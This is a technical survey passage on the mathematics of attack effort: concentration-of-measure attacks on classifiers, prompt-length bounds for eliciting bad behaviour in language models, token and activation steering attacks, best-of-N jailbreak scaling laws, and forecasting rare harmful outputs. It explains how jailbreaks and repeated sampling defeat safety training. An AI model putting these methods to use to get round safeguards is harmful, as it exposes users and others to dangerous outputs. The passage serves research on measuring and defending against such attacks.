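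Computer scientists had already met a version of this problem, in which n people announce bits one after another and a rule turns the bits into a shared decision. The problem is to find how many people a cheat must corrupt to get the decision they want. Lichtenstein, Linial and Saks studied such questions in *Some extremal problems arising from discrete control processes* (1989). In *Computational Concentration of Measure*, Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019) trace their method back to that work through a simpler proof by Kalai, Komargodski and Raz.

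Their theorem concerns a process of n random steps that ends in failure with probability p. An attacker who watches the steps and can replace some of their outcomes can cause the failure with probability at least 1 − δ by changing at most a constant times √(n ln(1/(pδ))) steps. An algorithm finds these changes in time polynomial in n/(pδ). The steps can depend on one another, as long as the attacker can sample the next step given any sequence of earlier ones.

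In 10,000 flips of a fair coin, the number of heads has a mean of 5,000 and a standard deviation of 50. The chance of getting about 5,238 or more heads is one in a million. A typical sequence has 5,000 heads, so changing 238 tails to heads is enough to reach that count. Half of all sequences need fewer changes, and about 390 changes are enough for all but 1 in 1,000 sequences.

Failures in other processes can depend on the steps in more complicated ways than a count of heads. For any failure set at all, Etesami and colleagues prove that an average of √(2n ln(1/p)) changes is enough. With 10,000 steps, the numbers are:

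| Failure rate | Changes to a typical sequence for a surplus of heads | Average number of changes that is enough for any failure set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 155 | 372 |
| 1 in a million | 238 | 526 |
| 1 in a billion | 300 | 644 |

The share of steps an attacker has to change falls as the process gets longer. To produce a one-in-a-million surplus, the attacker has to change 2.4% of the flips in a run of 10,000, but only 0.24% in a run of a million.

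### How the algorithm chooses

At each point in the process, the algorithm needs the probability that it will end in failure if nobody interferes any further. Call this f. It starts at p and has to finish at 1. The attacker fixes a threshold λ and takes the steps in order:

1. If some outcome of the next step would multiply f by e^λ or more, choose the best outcome, whatever chance would have produced.
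2. Otherwise, look at the outcome that chance has produced. If it divides f by e^λ or more, replace it with the best one.
3. Otherwise, leave the step alone.

The attacker replaces any outcome that would make failure impossible, so f never reaches zero and the process always ends in failure.

The number of changes follows from some bookkeeping with ln(1/f), the surprise of the failure given the steps so far. It begins at ln(1/p) nats and ends at zero. Each change saves the attacker at least λ nats. Chance works against the attacker, because f stays the same on average when nobody interferes, while its random ups and downs increase the average of ln(1/f). Etesami and colleagues show that this adds at most λ²/2 nats per step. If K is the average number of changes, then

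λK ≤ ln(1/p) + nλ²/2.

Dividing by λ and minimizing the right-hand side over λ gives λ = √(2 ln(1/p)/n) and K ≤ √(2n ln(1/p)). For a one-in-a-million failure in 10,000 steps, λ is about 0.053, so the attacker steps in only when a single step can change the probability of failure by at least about 5%. At about 0.053 nats per change, 526 changes are enough to remove the 13.8 nats of surprise at the start and up to 13.8 more that chance adds along the way.

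*Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) gave an earlier algorithm that looks for steps that add a fixed amount to f instead of multiplying it. This works when failures are fairly common, but once p falls below about 1/√n (1% for 10,000 steps), the number of changes grows too quickly and eventually exceeds the number of steps. The attacker's use of ratios matters for rare failures because a step that takes f from one in a million to two in a million adds almost nothing to f but removes 0.7 nats of surprise.

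### Small changes that are expensive to find

The attacker still has to know f. For a surplus of heads, f is easy to calculate, but for a complicated system the algorithm estimates it by running the rest of the process many times and counting failures. If only one run in a million fails, a useful estimate takes at least several million runs, and the attacker needs new estimates at every step. The number of changes grows with the square root of ln(1/p), but the running time grows at least in proportion to 1/p, which is exponential in the surprise. The polynomial-time guarantee therefore helps the attacker only while failures are not too rare.

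In an extreme case, the n steps are the examples from which a model learns, and the failure is that the trained model gets one particular image wrong. With a million independent examples and a failure that happens in one training run in a million, replacing about 5,300 examples, or half a percent of the data, is enough on average, and the replacements can all have correct labels. But each simulated run requires training the model again, so an attacker who had to follow the algorithm literally would need millions of training runs before making the first change.

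The algorithm also depends on using earlier replies to choose its next queries. Suppose a secret list contains 10,000 heads and tails, and failure means matching it in at least 5,238 places. A typical sequence matches in 5,000. Someone who knows the list can reach failure by changing 238 wrong flips, but someone who has to write down all their attempts in advance can only guess which flips are wrong. The chance of guessing 238 wrong flips correctly is lower than the chance of a coin landing heads 238 times in a row. Etesami and colleagues use secret lists like this to prove that *non-adaptive* methods, which fix all their queries before seeing any replies, need exponentially many queries.

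Their algorithm can learn the list one entry at a time. It compares how often random continuations fail after a head and after a tail, and uses the difference to tell which one the list contains. Most of these trial sequences differ from the original in thousands of places, far more than the attacker will finally change. The attacker needs these distant trials because, if it tried only sequences within the permitted distance, every reply before the first success would be "no failure", and it could have chosen every attempt in advance.

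For straight-line distance under Gaussian noise, the guarantee is much weaker. The algorithm finds a failure within a distance that grows roughly as n^¼, while the isoperimetric inequality implies that one exists within a distance that doesn't depend on n. The white-box searches on image classifiers came much closer to the inequality's limit, presumably because they could use the network's internals and the network's boundaries were nearly flat.

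### Real data are less concentrated

Natural images are not Gaussian noise and may not be concentrated in the same way. Gilmer and colleagues tested this with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They took the direction in which the images vary most and marked off the 1% that lay furthest along it. The average distance from an image to this set was 6.59, but the average distance to the nearest error of an ordinary network with a 0.7% failure rate was only 1.3. So the images themselves don't force errors to be that close, and a classifier could in principle make as many mistakes and be far harder to attack.

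In a direction along which the images hardly vary, a set containing only 1 in 10,000 images was an average of 0.084 away. This set was a hundred times rarer than the first but almost 80 times closer. The flat-boundary formula can account for this if σ differs between directions, in which case p alone doesn't determine the distance. A defender could therefore lower the failure rate a great deal by removing the more common failures in the first direction, without increasing the smallest change an attacker needs to make.

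Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, searched systematically for such well-placed sets. Among sets of a certain shape that contain a given share of the images, their method picks the one with the fewest other images within the attacker's reach. In most of their tests, far fewer images were within reach of that set than of the errors made by the best models of the time. Concentration therefore could not be the only reason those models were vulnerable.

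It is harder to say how much of the vulnerability is due to concentration. *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (2020) questioned how closely estimates from a sample of images match the true limit. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓₚ-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) raised a similar doubt and developed a more accurate method. Even if a well-placed set of errors exists, there may be no known training method that produces a classifier with exactly those errors. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) argues that any realistic limit must also take into account the images' labels, which concentration alone ignores.

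The square-root law gives an upper bound on how far an attacker must move an input, but only where the data are concentrated. The bound is higher for real images, but that does little to protect a defender whose model has failures at much smaller distances.

### When the correct answer changes too

Ford and colleagues assumed that adding noise to an image never changes what it shows. This is safe for a change of 0.2 spread over a photograph, which nobody would notice, but less safe for text, where inserting "not" can reverse the correct answer. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* compares several definitions of a successful attack. Under some of them, an attacker succeeds whenever the classifier's answer differs from the correct answer for the *original* input. If the alteration changes the correct answer, a classifier that gives the new correct answer would count as having failed.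 Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody avoid this by counting an attack as successful only when the classifier's answer is wrong for the altered input.

If an attacker can change inputs enough to make examples from two classes identical, even a classifier that never fails without an attacker is vulnerable. The two spheres had radii of 1 and 1.3. An attacker who can move points off the spheres by 0.15 can bring a point from either one to a radius of 1.15, where no classifier can determine which sphere it came from. Making ordinary failures rarer does not remove this limit. Dohmatob (2020), in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, separates such limits, which depend on how close the classes are to each other, from the more common results that start from a classifier's ordinary errors.

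### Image classifiers in 2026

Image classifiers remain easy to fool with small changes, although adversarial training has helped. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed 186 adversarially trained models. On CIFAR-10, the usual test lets an attacker change each colour value by up to 8 steps on a scale of 255. Under this attack, the 98 models tested classify an average of 53.4% of images correctly, and the most robust model classifies 75.3% correctly. On ImageNet, where the limit is 4 steps, the average over 30 models is 46.7%.

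*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) includes new measurements on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with the same limit of 4 steps. One of the models classifies 79.1% of the photographs correctly without an attack and 53.1% with one.

Making a model more robust also lowers its accuracy on ordinary images. The most robust CIFAR-10 model classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, while the best model without adversarial training reaches 99.5%. Bunzel compared models with the same or a similar architecture and found an average loss of between 3.5 and 17.5 percentage points, depending on the test. The most robust model therefore fails on about one unaltered image in 16, far more often than the one-in-a-million rate at which the square-root law would matter most.

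## Length of input: how much text it takes to bring out a rare behaviour in a language model

An attacker who can type anything into a chatbot may still face a limit on how much text they can send. A language model, the program behind a chatbot, generates each piece of text based on everything before it, so a longer message can influence the reply more.

In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) worked out how long a message must be to guarantee that it brings out a behaviour of a given rarity. Under the assumptions of their framework, Behavior Expectation Bounds, the length grows in proportion to the surprise of the behaviour, as in Kirchner's argument.

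### A model as a mixture

Language models learn from many kinds of text, including polite articles and abusive forum threads. Wolf and colleagues treat a model as a mixture of two sources of text, a badly behaved one, P₋, and a well-behaved one, P₊:

P(text) = α P₋(text) + (1 − α) P₊(text).

The weight α is the probability of the bad source before the model has read anything. A prompt s changes the weights by Bayes' rule, so the odds in favour of the bad source become

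α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s).

Suppose α is one in a billion, and each sentence of the prompt is about 150 times as likely to come from the bad source as from the good one, which amounts to about 5 nats of evidence per sentence. After four sentences the odds are about 2 to 1 against the bad source, and after five they are about 70 to 1 in its favour. From then on, the model writes almost exactly as the bad source would.

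Wolf and colleagues write β for the least evidence that a sentence supplies on average. However many sentences the bad source has already written, the KL divergence between its next sentence and the good source's must average more than β nats. They also give every reply a behaviour score from −1 (worst) to +1 (best). The length then follows in four steps:

1. Draw n sentences from the bad source. They supply more than βn nats on average, so at least one such prompt supplies that much.
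2. After that prompt, the good source has a weight of less than e^(−βn)/α.
3. The model's average score differs from the bad source's by at most twice this weight, because scores span a range of 2.
4. To bring the difference below ε, make 2e^(−βn)/α smaller than ε.

Solving for n, with a spare factor of two that Wolf and colleagues leave in their proof, gives a sufficient length of

n = (1/β)(ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4) sentences.

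With ε = 0.01, the numbers are:

| Weight of the bad source, α | Surprise in nats | Sentences at β = 5 | Sentences at β = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| 1 in a million | 13.8 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 in a billion | 20.7 | 5.3 | 1.3 |

Each thousandfold cut in α adds 1.4 sentences at β = 5 and about a third of a sentence at β = 20. Kirchner's argument didn't include a figure for how much text each nat requires. Here each nat requires at most 1/β sentences, and that amount stays the same however rare the behaviour is.

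The failure rate p depends on the messages that ordinary users send, so it can differ from the weight α. The two are about equal if the bad source always fails, the good source never does, and ordinary messages favour neither. The formula gives a sufficient length, but the attacker may need less. Since β is an average, one well-chosen sentence could supply far more evidence.

### Extra replies and protective instructions

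A company could generate n replies to every message and send only the best behaved. It would then send a bad reply only if all n were bad, so the attacker has to make the good source's remaining weight about n times smaller, which takes (ln n)/β more sentences. With 1,000 replies and β = 5, the company does a thousand times as much computing for each message, and the attacker writes 1.4 more sentences.

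Companies also put fixed instructions in front of the user's text. If these read like the good source's writing, each sentence is evidence against the bad source, and the attacker has to cancel it. Wolf and colleagues use β′ for the upper limit on the average evidence each such sentence supplies. A prefix of L sentences then increases the sufficient length by (β′/β)L sentences, plus a term that grows with √L, plus one sentence. Doubling a long prefix therefore nearly doubles what it adds, whereas making the behaviour a thousand times rarer adds only a fixed amount.

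In a conversation, the model's own polite replies have the same effect. The attacker needs more text in total than in a single long message, and the difference grows as the replies get longer.

### Measurements on Llama 2

Nobody knows how to extract the two sources from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues used substitutes. For the good source, they used Meta's 2023 model Llama 2 13B chat, which had undergone alignment training (rewarding replies people judge helpful and harmless). For the bad source, they trained a copy of that model on statements expressing the undesirable side of a trait. With the trait "agreeableness", they estimated β at about 20 nats per sentence and β′ at about 30. With anti-immigration views, β was about half as large. Their estimates of ln(1/α) ranged from 18 to 30, which puts α between about 1 in 66 million and 1 in 11 trillion.

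They then gave the chat model prompts drawn from a substitute bad source and recorded how quickly its replies changed. The results implied that ln(1/α)/β was about 3 sentences, and the replies did turn bad after roughly that much text. The model's standard protective instructions delayed the change by about one sentence. An attacker would need white-box access to repeat this experiment, because the bad source is a retrained copy of the target.

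### Rarer but quicker to call up

Wolf and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama 2 13B before alignment training and estimated β at only 1 to 2 nats per sentence, about a fifth of the value after training. A possible reason is that the model writes bad sentences fairly often before alignment training, so one more is weak evidence about what comes next. After training, its ordinary replies hardly ever contain such sentences, so a single one is strong evidence.

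A defence can therefore make a behaviour both rarer and easier to bring out. Suppose training cuts α from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a billion and raises β from 1.5 to 7.5. The behaviour is now a million times rarer, but the sufficient length falls from 8.6 sentences to 3.6. The length falls whenever β grows by a larger factor than the sum in the formula's brackets. Here β grows fivefold, while the sum roughly doubles.

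Training still helped in the experiments. After one sentence, the untrained model gave some bad replies, while the chat model gave none. The two models received prompts in different formats, which might account for part of the difference in β. Wolf and colleagues only conjectured that alignment training raises β.

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, found less support for it. They fitted a similar mixture formula to Llama 3.1 8B before and after alignment training, using prompts that filled most of the model's context window. Training lowered the starting weight of harmful behaviour, but the model picked up the behaviour from examples about as well as before. If so, training lengthens the prompt an attacker needs, but only in proportion to the logarithm of the reduction in starting weight. In small models trained from scratch, a small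 amount of training on good examples mostly changed the starting weights, while a method that contrasts good examples with bad ones also changed what the model had learned about each kind of text.

### Evidence that builds up more slowly

If β is constant, the fiftieth sentence adds as much evidence as the first. Wolf and colleagues also considered the case where each sentence adds less than the one before, so that n sentences supply about βn^(1−η) nats, with η between 0 and 1. The attacker then needs about (ln(1/α)/β)^(1/(1−η)) sentences. With η = ½, this is the square of the number needed when β is constant, so tripling the surprise, ln(1/α), makes the required prompt nine times as long.

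Newer measurements favour this version. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters up to 128 examples of how a persona, such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist, would answer yes-or-no questions. They modelled the log-odds that the model would answer in character as

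b + γN^(1−η),

where N is the number of examples, b is the log-odds at the start (negative for an unlikely persona) and γ is the strength of the evidence. The probability of answering in character stays low at first, rises steeply around the point where the log-odds cross zero, and then levels off. On Llama 3.1 8B, the formula's predictions for data left out of the fitting had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. It also predicted the number of examples at which the persona would take over, with a correlation of 0.97.

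Bigelow and colleagues also found that changing the model's activations in a fixed direction adds a roughly constant amount to the log-odds, unless the change is too large. An attacker with white-box access could therefore change the activations to need fewer examples, or a defender could change them so that an attacker needs more. They fitted the formula to average behaviour and left larger and more capable models to future work. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) uses a curve of the same shape for models that infer the structure of a graph from examples, with lower starting odds for more complex structures.

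### Bits of input for bits of output

In the mixture account, the attacker wants a kind of behaviour, in any wording. Dictating the exact words is harder, but it makes the link between input length and surprise easier to measure. In *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens*, Fort (2025) measured how many words an attacker can dictate by controlling part of the input.

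A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each input token into a list of numbers called activations. Fort found that the longest output an attacker can dictate is proportional to the number of input positions whose activations the attacker controls:

t_max = κa.

Here a is the number of positions, t_max is the number of output tokens at which half of the attempts succeed, and κ is a constant for each model. The targets were random strings of tokens. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 entries, a random token has an average surprise of at least 15.6 bits, whatever probabilities the model assigns. The surprise of the target therefore grows roughly in proportion to its length, and so does the number of positions the attacker needs.

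To compare attacks of different kinds, Fort divides the bits that the attacker controls in the input by the bits this fixes in the output. The result is the *attack resistance*, χ. An earlier version, *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (2023), gives both attacks for Pythia-70M, a small research model:

| | Activations | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Bits the attacker controls per input position | 8,192 | 15.6 |
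| Output tokens dictated per input position | 24.2 | 0.12 |
| Bits of input control per bit of output control | 21.7 | 8.3 |

An attacker who controls the activations at one position can dictate about 200 times as many output tokens as one who controls only the token there. Counted in bits, the token attack is more efficient, but only by a factor of 2.6. Fort points out that models learn from tokens and are never exposed to most of the activations an attacker could set.

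The models that Fort tested had between 33 million and 2.8 billion parameters. Their resistance for activations was between 15 and 29, except for Phi-1, a Microsoft model, at 49. Larger models were not consistently more resistant. Placing 2,000 unrelated tokens between the controlled position and the output reduced the number of tokens an attacker could dictate through that position's activations by two thirds, to about 8.

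Few attackers need the model to produce exact words. Someone seeking harmful instructions would accept any of an enormous number of wordings, and the surprise of getting any one of these is much lower than that of getting a particular one. Fort's ratios are also only upper bounds on resistance, as with any search for attacks, because a better search might find a more efficient attack.

### Which outputs a prompt can reach

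Control theory studies how to steer systems such as aircraft, including which states a controller can reach and how much effort that takes. *Taming AI Bots* (2023) applied this to language models, and called a model controllable if, for any meaningful sentence, some starting text leads the model to it almost surely. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) dropped the restriction to meaningful text, as an attacker would. It defined the *reachable set* as all the outputs that some prompt of at most k tokens can produce when placed before a fixed passage.

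They searched for such prompts on three models with 7 to 40 billion parameters, using passages from Wikipedia and a single output token as the target. With up to 10 prompt tokens, they could force the passage's true next token at least 97% of the time and the model's 75 most likely next tokens at least 85% of the time. For targets drawn evenly from the whole vocabulary, the success rate was 46% on Falcon-7B. Fort's result is similar, even though Pythia-70M is a hundred times smaller. It took about 12 input tokens to have an even chance of forcing one random token.

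Rarer targets were therefore less likely to be reachable, but among the targets that Bhargava and colleagues did reach, rarity had almost no effect on prompt length. Some of the least likely tokens in the vocabulary became the most likely after four prompt tokens or fewer. This is hard to reconcile with prompt length being proportional to surprise, at least for single tokens and short prompts. The search may also have missed some reachable targets.

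Bhargava and colleagues also proved a limit on how far an attacker can control a single attention layer, the part of a model in which tokens exchange information. The fixed passage pushes the layer's output in some direction. The attacker's k tokens must cancel any part of that push that points away from the target, and together they can cancel at most kγ, where γ here depends on the passage and the layer's parameters. If a target requires twice as much cancelling, the minimum number of attacker tokens therefore doubles. Unlike the formula of Wolf and colleagues, this is a lower bound, but it measures distance inside one layer and doesn't directly measure probability. A full model has many layers, and the theorem doesn't cover them together.

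### Whether models are mixtures

Any probability distribution can be split into two parts in countless ways, so calling a model a mixture assumes very little. The theorem also requires the bad source to keep behaving badly after every prompt and its text to remain distinguishable from the good source's.

Training could break the first condition. If a company trained a model to refuse harmful requests however much bad text came before them, texts that began badly would end in a refusal, and a source that stayed bad would have no weight. The theorem applies only when this weight, α, is above zero, but about 47 sentences would overcome even a weight of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ at β = 5.

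Evidence conflicts on whether models update as the mixture requires. Arora and colleagues tested seven models with up to 405 billion parameters and found that formulas with no Bayesian basis fitted about as well as theirs, although theirs predicted better from the first few examples in the small models they had trained. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a stricter requirement. When the order of the data carries no information, a Bayesian's predictions should not drift on average as it adds data drawn from those predictions. They found that language models violate this requirement and concluded that the models are not Bayesian. The length formula could still hold, since it needs only log-odds that keep rising as bad text accumulates.

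Some evidence may have no effect on a model. In *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4.1 played a poor person in a simulated gambling study for up to 50 rounds. Its assessment of risk was essentially the same in the last round as in the first, whatever the gambling machines paid out. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) describes a more direct way to test the mixture, by reading the weights of three personas from a model's internal state as statements accumulate.

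A separate filter is outside the mixture, so text that shifts the mixture's weights may not affect the filter. Any monitor that can compare the two sources also gets about β nats of evidence per sentence from the same text.

### Whether length is a cost

Sending fifty sentences takes hardly more effort than sending five. Wolf and colleagues suggest that limits on prompt length could in theory protect a model. At β = 5, though, a limit that stopped the one-in-a-billion behaviour would have to be below about five sentences, and few people could use a chatbot with that limit. Length matters more to attackers who control only a small part of the input, such as a product review that a model reads on someone else's behalf.

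Finding the right text usually takes more computation than sending it. Fort's attack on tokens needed about 33 input tokens to dictate four output tokens. The search went through the input positions one at a time and tried all of the roughly 50,000 possible tokens at each, for a total of about 1.7 million runs of the model. Trying every combination of 33 tokens would take about 10^155 runs. The search avoids this because each run shows how likely the target output is, even when the attack is still far from working.

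## Attempts: how many tries a rare failure takes

Many attackers, unlike Fort, cannot tell how close an attempt came to working. They see only a refusal or a harmful reply and can only try again, so we can measure their effort by the number of tries.

### Blind repetition

Suppose that each try causes the failure with probability p, whatever happened on earlier tries. All of k tries miss with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

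1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each try independently causes the failure with a small probability p, the attacker needs about 0.7/p tries for a 50% chance of success, 3/p for a 95% chance, and 1/p on average. The number of tries therefore grows exponentially with the failure's surprise, −log p, as it does for an attacker who picks the best of k random messages.

An attacker can send the same message every time, because a chatbot chooses its words partly at random. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 undisguised harmful requests to five small language models, 10,000 times each, and used another model to judge the replies. The table gives the share of requests that got a harmful reply when the model always chose its most likely next word, and the share that got at least one harmful reply in 10,000 random tries.

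| Model | Most likely reply | 10,000 random replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The ranking of the models can depend on how many tries the testers allow. With few tries, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after about 1,000 tries it had done so for more requests than Qwen2.5-7B.

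Counting tries can mislead when attackers have a limited budget. *SecPO* (2026) describes a training method that cut attack success rates about tenfold by teaching models to resist instructions hidden in the material they read. Among attacks that still succeeded, the average number of queries rose from 109 to 227, and the average cost rose from $5.92 to $34.90. These averages leave out every failed attack, so the doubling in queries can understate how much more effort a success takes.

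Suppose attackers give up after 500 blind tries. If each try has a 1 in 100 chance of working, those who succeed need 97 tries on average. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, they need 230, and if it is 1 in a million, they need 250. The average can't go much above half the limit, however rare the failure becomes, but the share of attackers who succeed falls from 99% in the first case to 0.05% in the last.

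### Requests that differ in difficulty

The 313 requests must have had very different failure rates. If Llama-3.1-8B had failed on 1.6% of tries for each request, practically all of them would have produced a failure within 400 tries, but a quarter had still produced none after 10,000.

A request with failure rate p survives k tries with probability (1 − p)^k. The share of requests that an attacker breaks within k tries is therefore

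1 − E[(1 − p)^k],

where E stands for the average over all requests.

Suppose half the requests fail on 1 try in 100 and the other half on 1 in 100 million. The average failure rate is 1 in 200. The next table compares the share of requests broken with the share that would be broken if every request failed at the average rate.

| Tries per request | Share broken | Prediction from the average rate |
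|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 4.8% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 31.7% | 39.4% |
| 1,000 | 50.0% | 99.3% |
| 1 million | 50.5% | 100% |
| 100 million | 81.6% | 100% |

The prediction is good for the first ten tries and then goes badly wrong. Going by the average rate, 277 tries should break three quarters of the requests, but it takes 69 million. The easy requests account for nearly all of the average, and they have all been broken after 1,000 tries. The error is always toward too few tries, because (1 − p)^k is convex in p, so its average is never less than its value at the average p.

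A single average can also hide a big improvement. If the company made the hard half of the requests perfectly safe, the average failure rate would fall by only one part in a million, but no number of attempts would make the system fail on those requests.

The average applies to an attacker who picks a request at random each time and doesn't care which one succeeds. This attacker needs about 200 tries, while one who wants the answer to a particular hard request needs 100 million.

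### Power laws and exponentials

Real requests differ in their failure rates, and those that haven't produced a failure after k tries mostly have rates below about 1/k. The share of requests without a failure falls more slowly as k grows if many requests have very low rates.

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, give a formula for this. They write P for the probability that a reply to a given request is safe, which is 1 − p. The highest value that P approaches is e^(−μ). If some requests are almost perfectly safe, μ is zero, and if even the safest request keeps some risk, μ is positive. The formula requires the share of requests close to this maximum to shrink as a power of the distance from it:

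Pr(P ≥ e^(−μ)(1 − ε)) ≈ c ε^ν for small ε.

A small ν means that many requests are about as safe as the safest. After a large number of tries k, the unbroken share is then

E[P^k] ≈ c Γ(ν + 1) k^(−ν) e^(−μk),

where Γ, the gamma function, contributes only a constant.

When μ is zero, the exponential factor disappears and the unbroken share falls as a power of k. With ν = ½, for example, an attacker needs 100 times as many tries for each tenfold reduction in the unbroken share.

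When μ is positive, the exponential factor eventually falls faster than the power. If ν is still ½ but even the safest request fails on 1 try in 1,000, this happens after about 500 tries. From then on, 2,300 more tries are always enough for another tenfold cut. In the example with two kinds of request, the exponential fall begins only at around 100 million tries, because the safest requests fail that rarely.

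Halder and colleagues compared two models under an attack that adds specially chosen text to each request. Without the added text, the share of requests not yet broken generally fell as a power law as attempts increased, which appears as a straight line on logarithmic scales. With the added text, the line stayed roughly straight for the stronger model, GPT-Turbo-4.5, but curved substantially for the weaker one, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The researchers attribute this difference to the attack giving the weaker model some risk of failure on every request, while the stronger one remained almost perfectly safe on some requests.

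The difference matters most to an attacker who wants to break nearly everything. Each further cut in the unbroken share takes many times more tries than the last against the stronger model, but eventually takes the same number each time against the weaker one.

### Doubts about both laws

Biroli (2026) argues in *Escaping Alignment* that the apparent power law is not a real one and that the exponential may come from the test set. Biroli tested 400 harmful requests on small open models, with up to 10,000 random variations of each. A real power law would have a constant exponent ν, but ν rose from 0.1 at two tries to above 2 at 100 to 1,000 tries.

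Biroli explains this by assuming that the surprise of a failure follows a bell curve across requests. The requests still unbroken after k tries are roughly those whose failures have a surprise above ln k nats. The upper tail of a bell curve thins out faster and faster, so the unbroken share falls more steeply as k grows.

Any finite set of requests will eventually produce an exponential. The unbroken share of 400 requests is an average of 400 exponentials, one for each request, and the hardest request's exponential outlasts the others. Biroli found that larger subsets of the requests took more tries to reach this stage, as one would expect if the size of the set was responsible. The formula of Halder and colleagues is still mathematically correct, but it is unclear whether the bend in their curves shows a risk on every possible request or only on every request they tested.

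The result also depends on the judge. With a lenient judge, the exponential began after about 100 tries on one model, while with a stricter judge it had not begun after 10,000. When people checked a sample of the replies, 14% of those the lenient judge had flagged were actually harmful, compared with 79% for the stricter judge. A judge that wrongly flags 1 reply in 10,000 makes a perfectly safe request appear to fail at that rate, which alone would produce an exponential. Any count of failures over 10,000 tries, including the one by Angell and colleagues, is sensitive to such mistakes.

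Testers can use these laws to predict the effect of many tries from a few. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* describes a method that uses 100 samples to predict the success rate at 1,000 tries. Its average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. The method assumes a distribution of failure rates that leads to an exact power law. Biroli compared this power law with the bell curve on two models, fitting both to 100 variations of each request and predicting the share of requests still unbroken after up to 10,000. The bell curve's predictions were typically wrong by a factor of 1.2, and the power law's by factors of 1.7 and 1.9.

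Biroli also concludes that a wide spread of difficulty helps the defender against persistent attackers but hurts the defender against casual ones. In the earlier example, half the requests failed once in 100 tries on average and half once in 100 million, for an average surprise of 11.5 nats. The average surprise is the same if every request fails once in 100,000 tries. After 100 tries per request, an attacker has broken 32% of the requests in the uneven case and 0.1% in the even one. After a million tries per request, the attacker has broken about half in the uneven case and practically all in the even one.

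### Failure rates too small to observe

Testers who sample at random need as many tries to find a failure as blind attackers do. If they see no failure in n tries, they can be 95% confident only that p is below about 3/n. Showing that the third filter fails no more than once in a billion tries would take about three billion tries without a failure. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2025) points out that plain sampling almost always gives an estimate of zero when p is far below 1/n. In that case, it cannot distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 10 billion from one of 1 in 10²⁰.

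A test with no failures is still informative, because some requests come closer to failing than others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these differences to predict the highest failure rate of any request in a much larger set. These forecasts depend on the requests most likely to fail, while the laws for repeated tries depend on the safest requests in the same distribution.

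The forecasts use extreme-value theory, the statistics of extremes such as record floods. Let Q(n) be the failure rate that only 1 request in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that −ln Q(n), the surprisal of a failure at this rate, often falls as a power of n. They forecast by fitting this power law to the ten test requests with the highest failure rates and extrapolating to larger n.

Suppose the worst request in 100 has a failure rate of 1 in a million, and the worst in 1,000 has a rate of 1 in 1,000. The surprise, which is the negative natural log of the failure rate, has halved from 13.8 nats to 6.9. If it halves again with each tenfold increase in the number of requests, the worst request in 10,000 will fail on about 3% of tries, the worst in 100,000 on 18%, and the worst in a million on 42%. A company that tested only 1,000 requests, once each, would probably have seen no failures.

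In the main experiments, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They calculated how likely Anthropic's Claude models were to give one particular harmful answer, or a keyword from it, without waiting for it to appear. In another experiment, they varied the standing instructions a company might give the model and measured how likely it was to choose a misaligned action, such as seeking power, in a multiple-choice question.

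The next table shows the typical factor by which forecasts missed the true value. The comparison method fits a curve to all the requests instead of only the worst ones.

| What they forecast | Extreme-value method | Comparison method |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate of the worst request | 50 | 250 |
| Share of requests that often produce the keyword | 6 to 7 | 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer in the whole set | 20 | 300 |
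| Share of instructions that lead to a misaligned choice | 11 | 13,000 |

The typical error was a factor of 50, which is large, although this includes many cases where the true rate was tiny. The forecast for the worst request was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, while the other method's forecast was too low 72% of the time. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous ones because they could lead a company to release an unsafe model.

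The method's forecasts were more accurate in a smaller experiment that was closer to real use. Jones and colleagues sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained the keyword. Forecasts of the worst request's failure rate were off by a factor of only about 1.5.

These forecasts covered sets of requests at most a thousand times larger than the test. They also assumed that future requests would come from the same distribution as the tested ones, so they don't apply to an attacker who adapts to the model's replies.

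### Why importance sampling is a search for attacks

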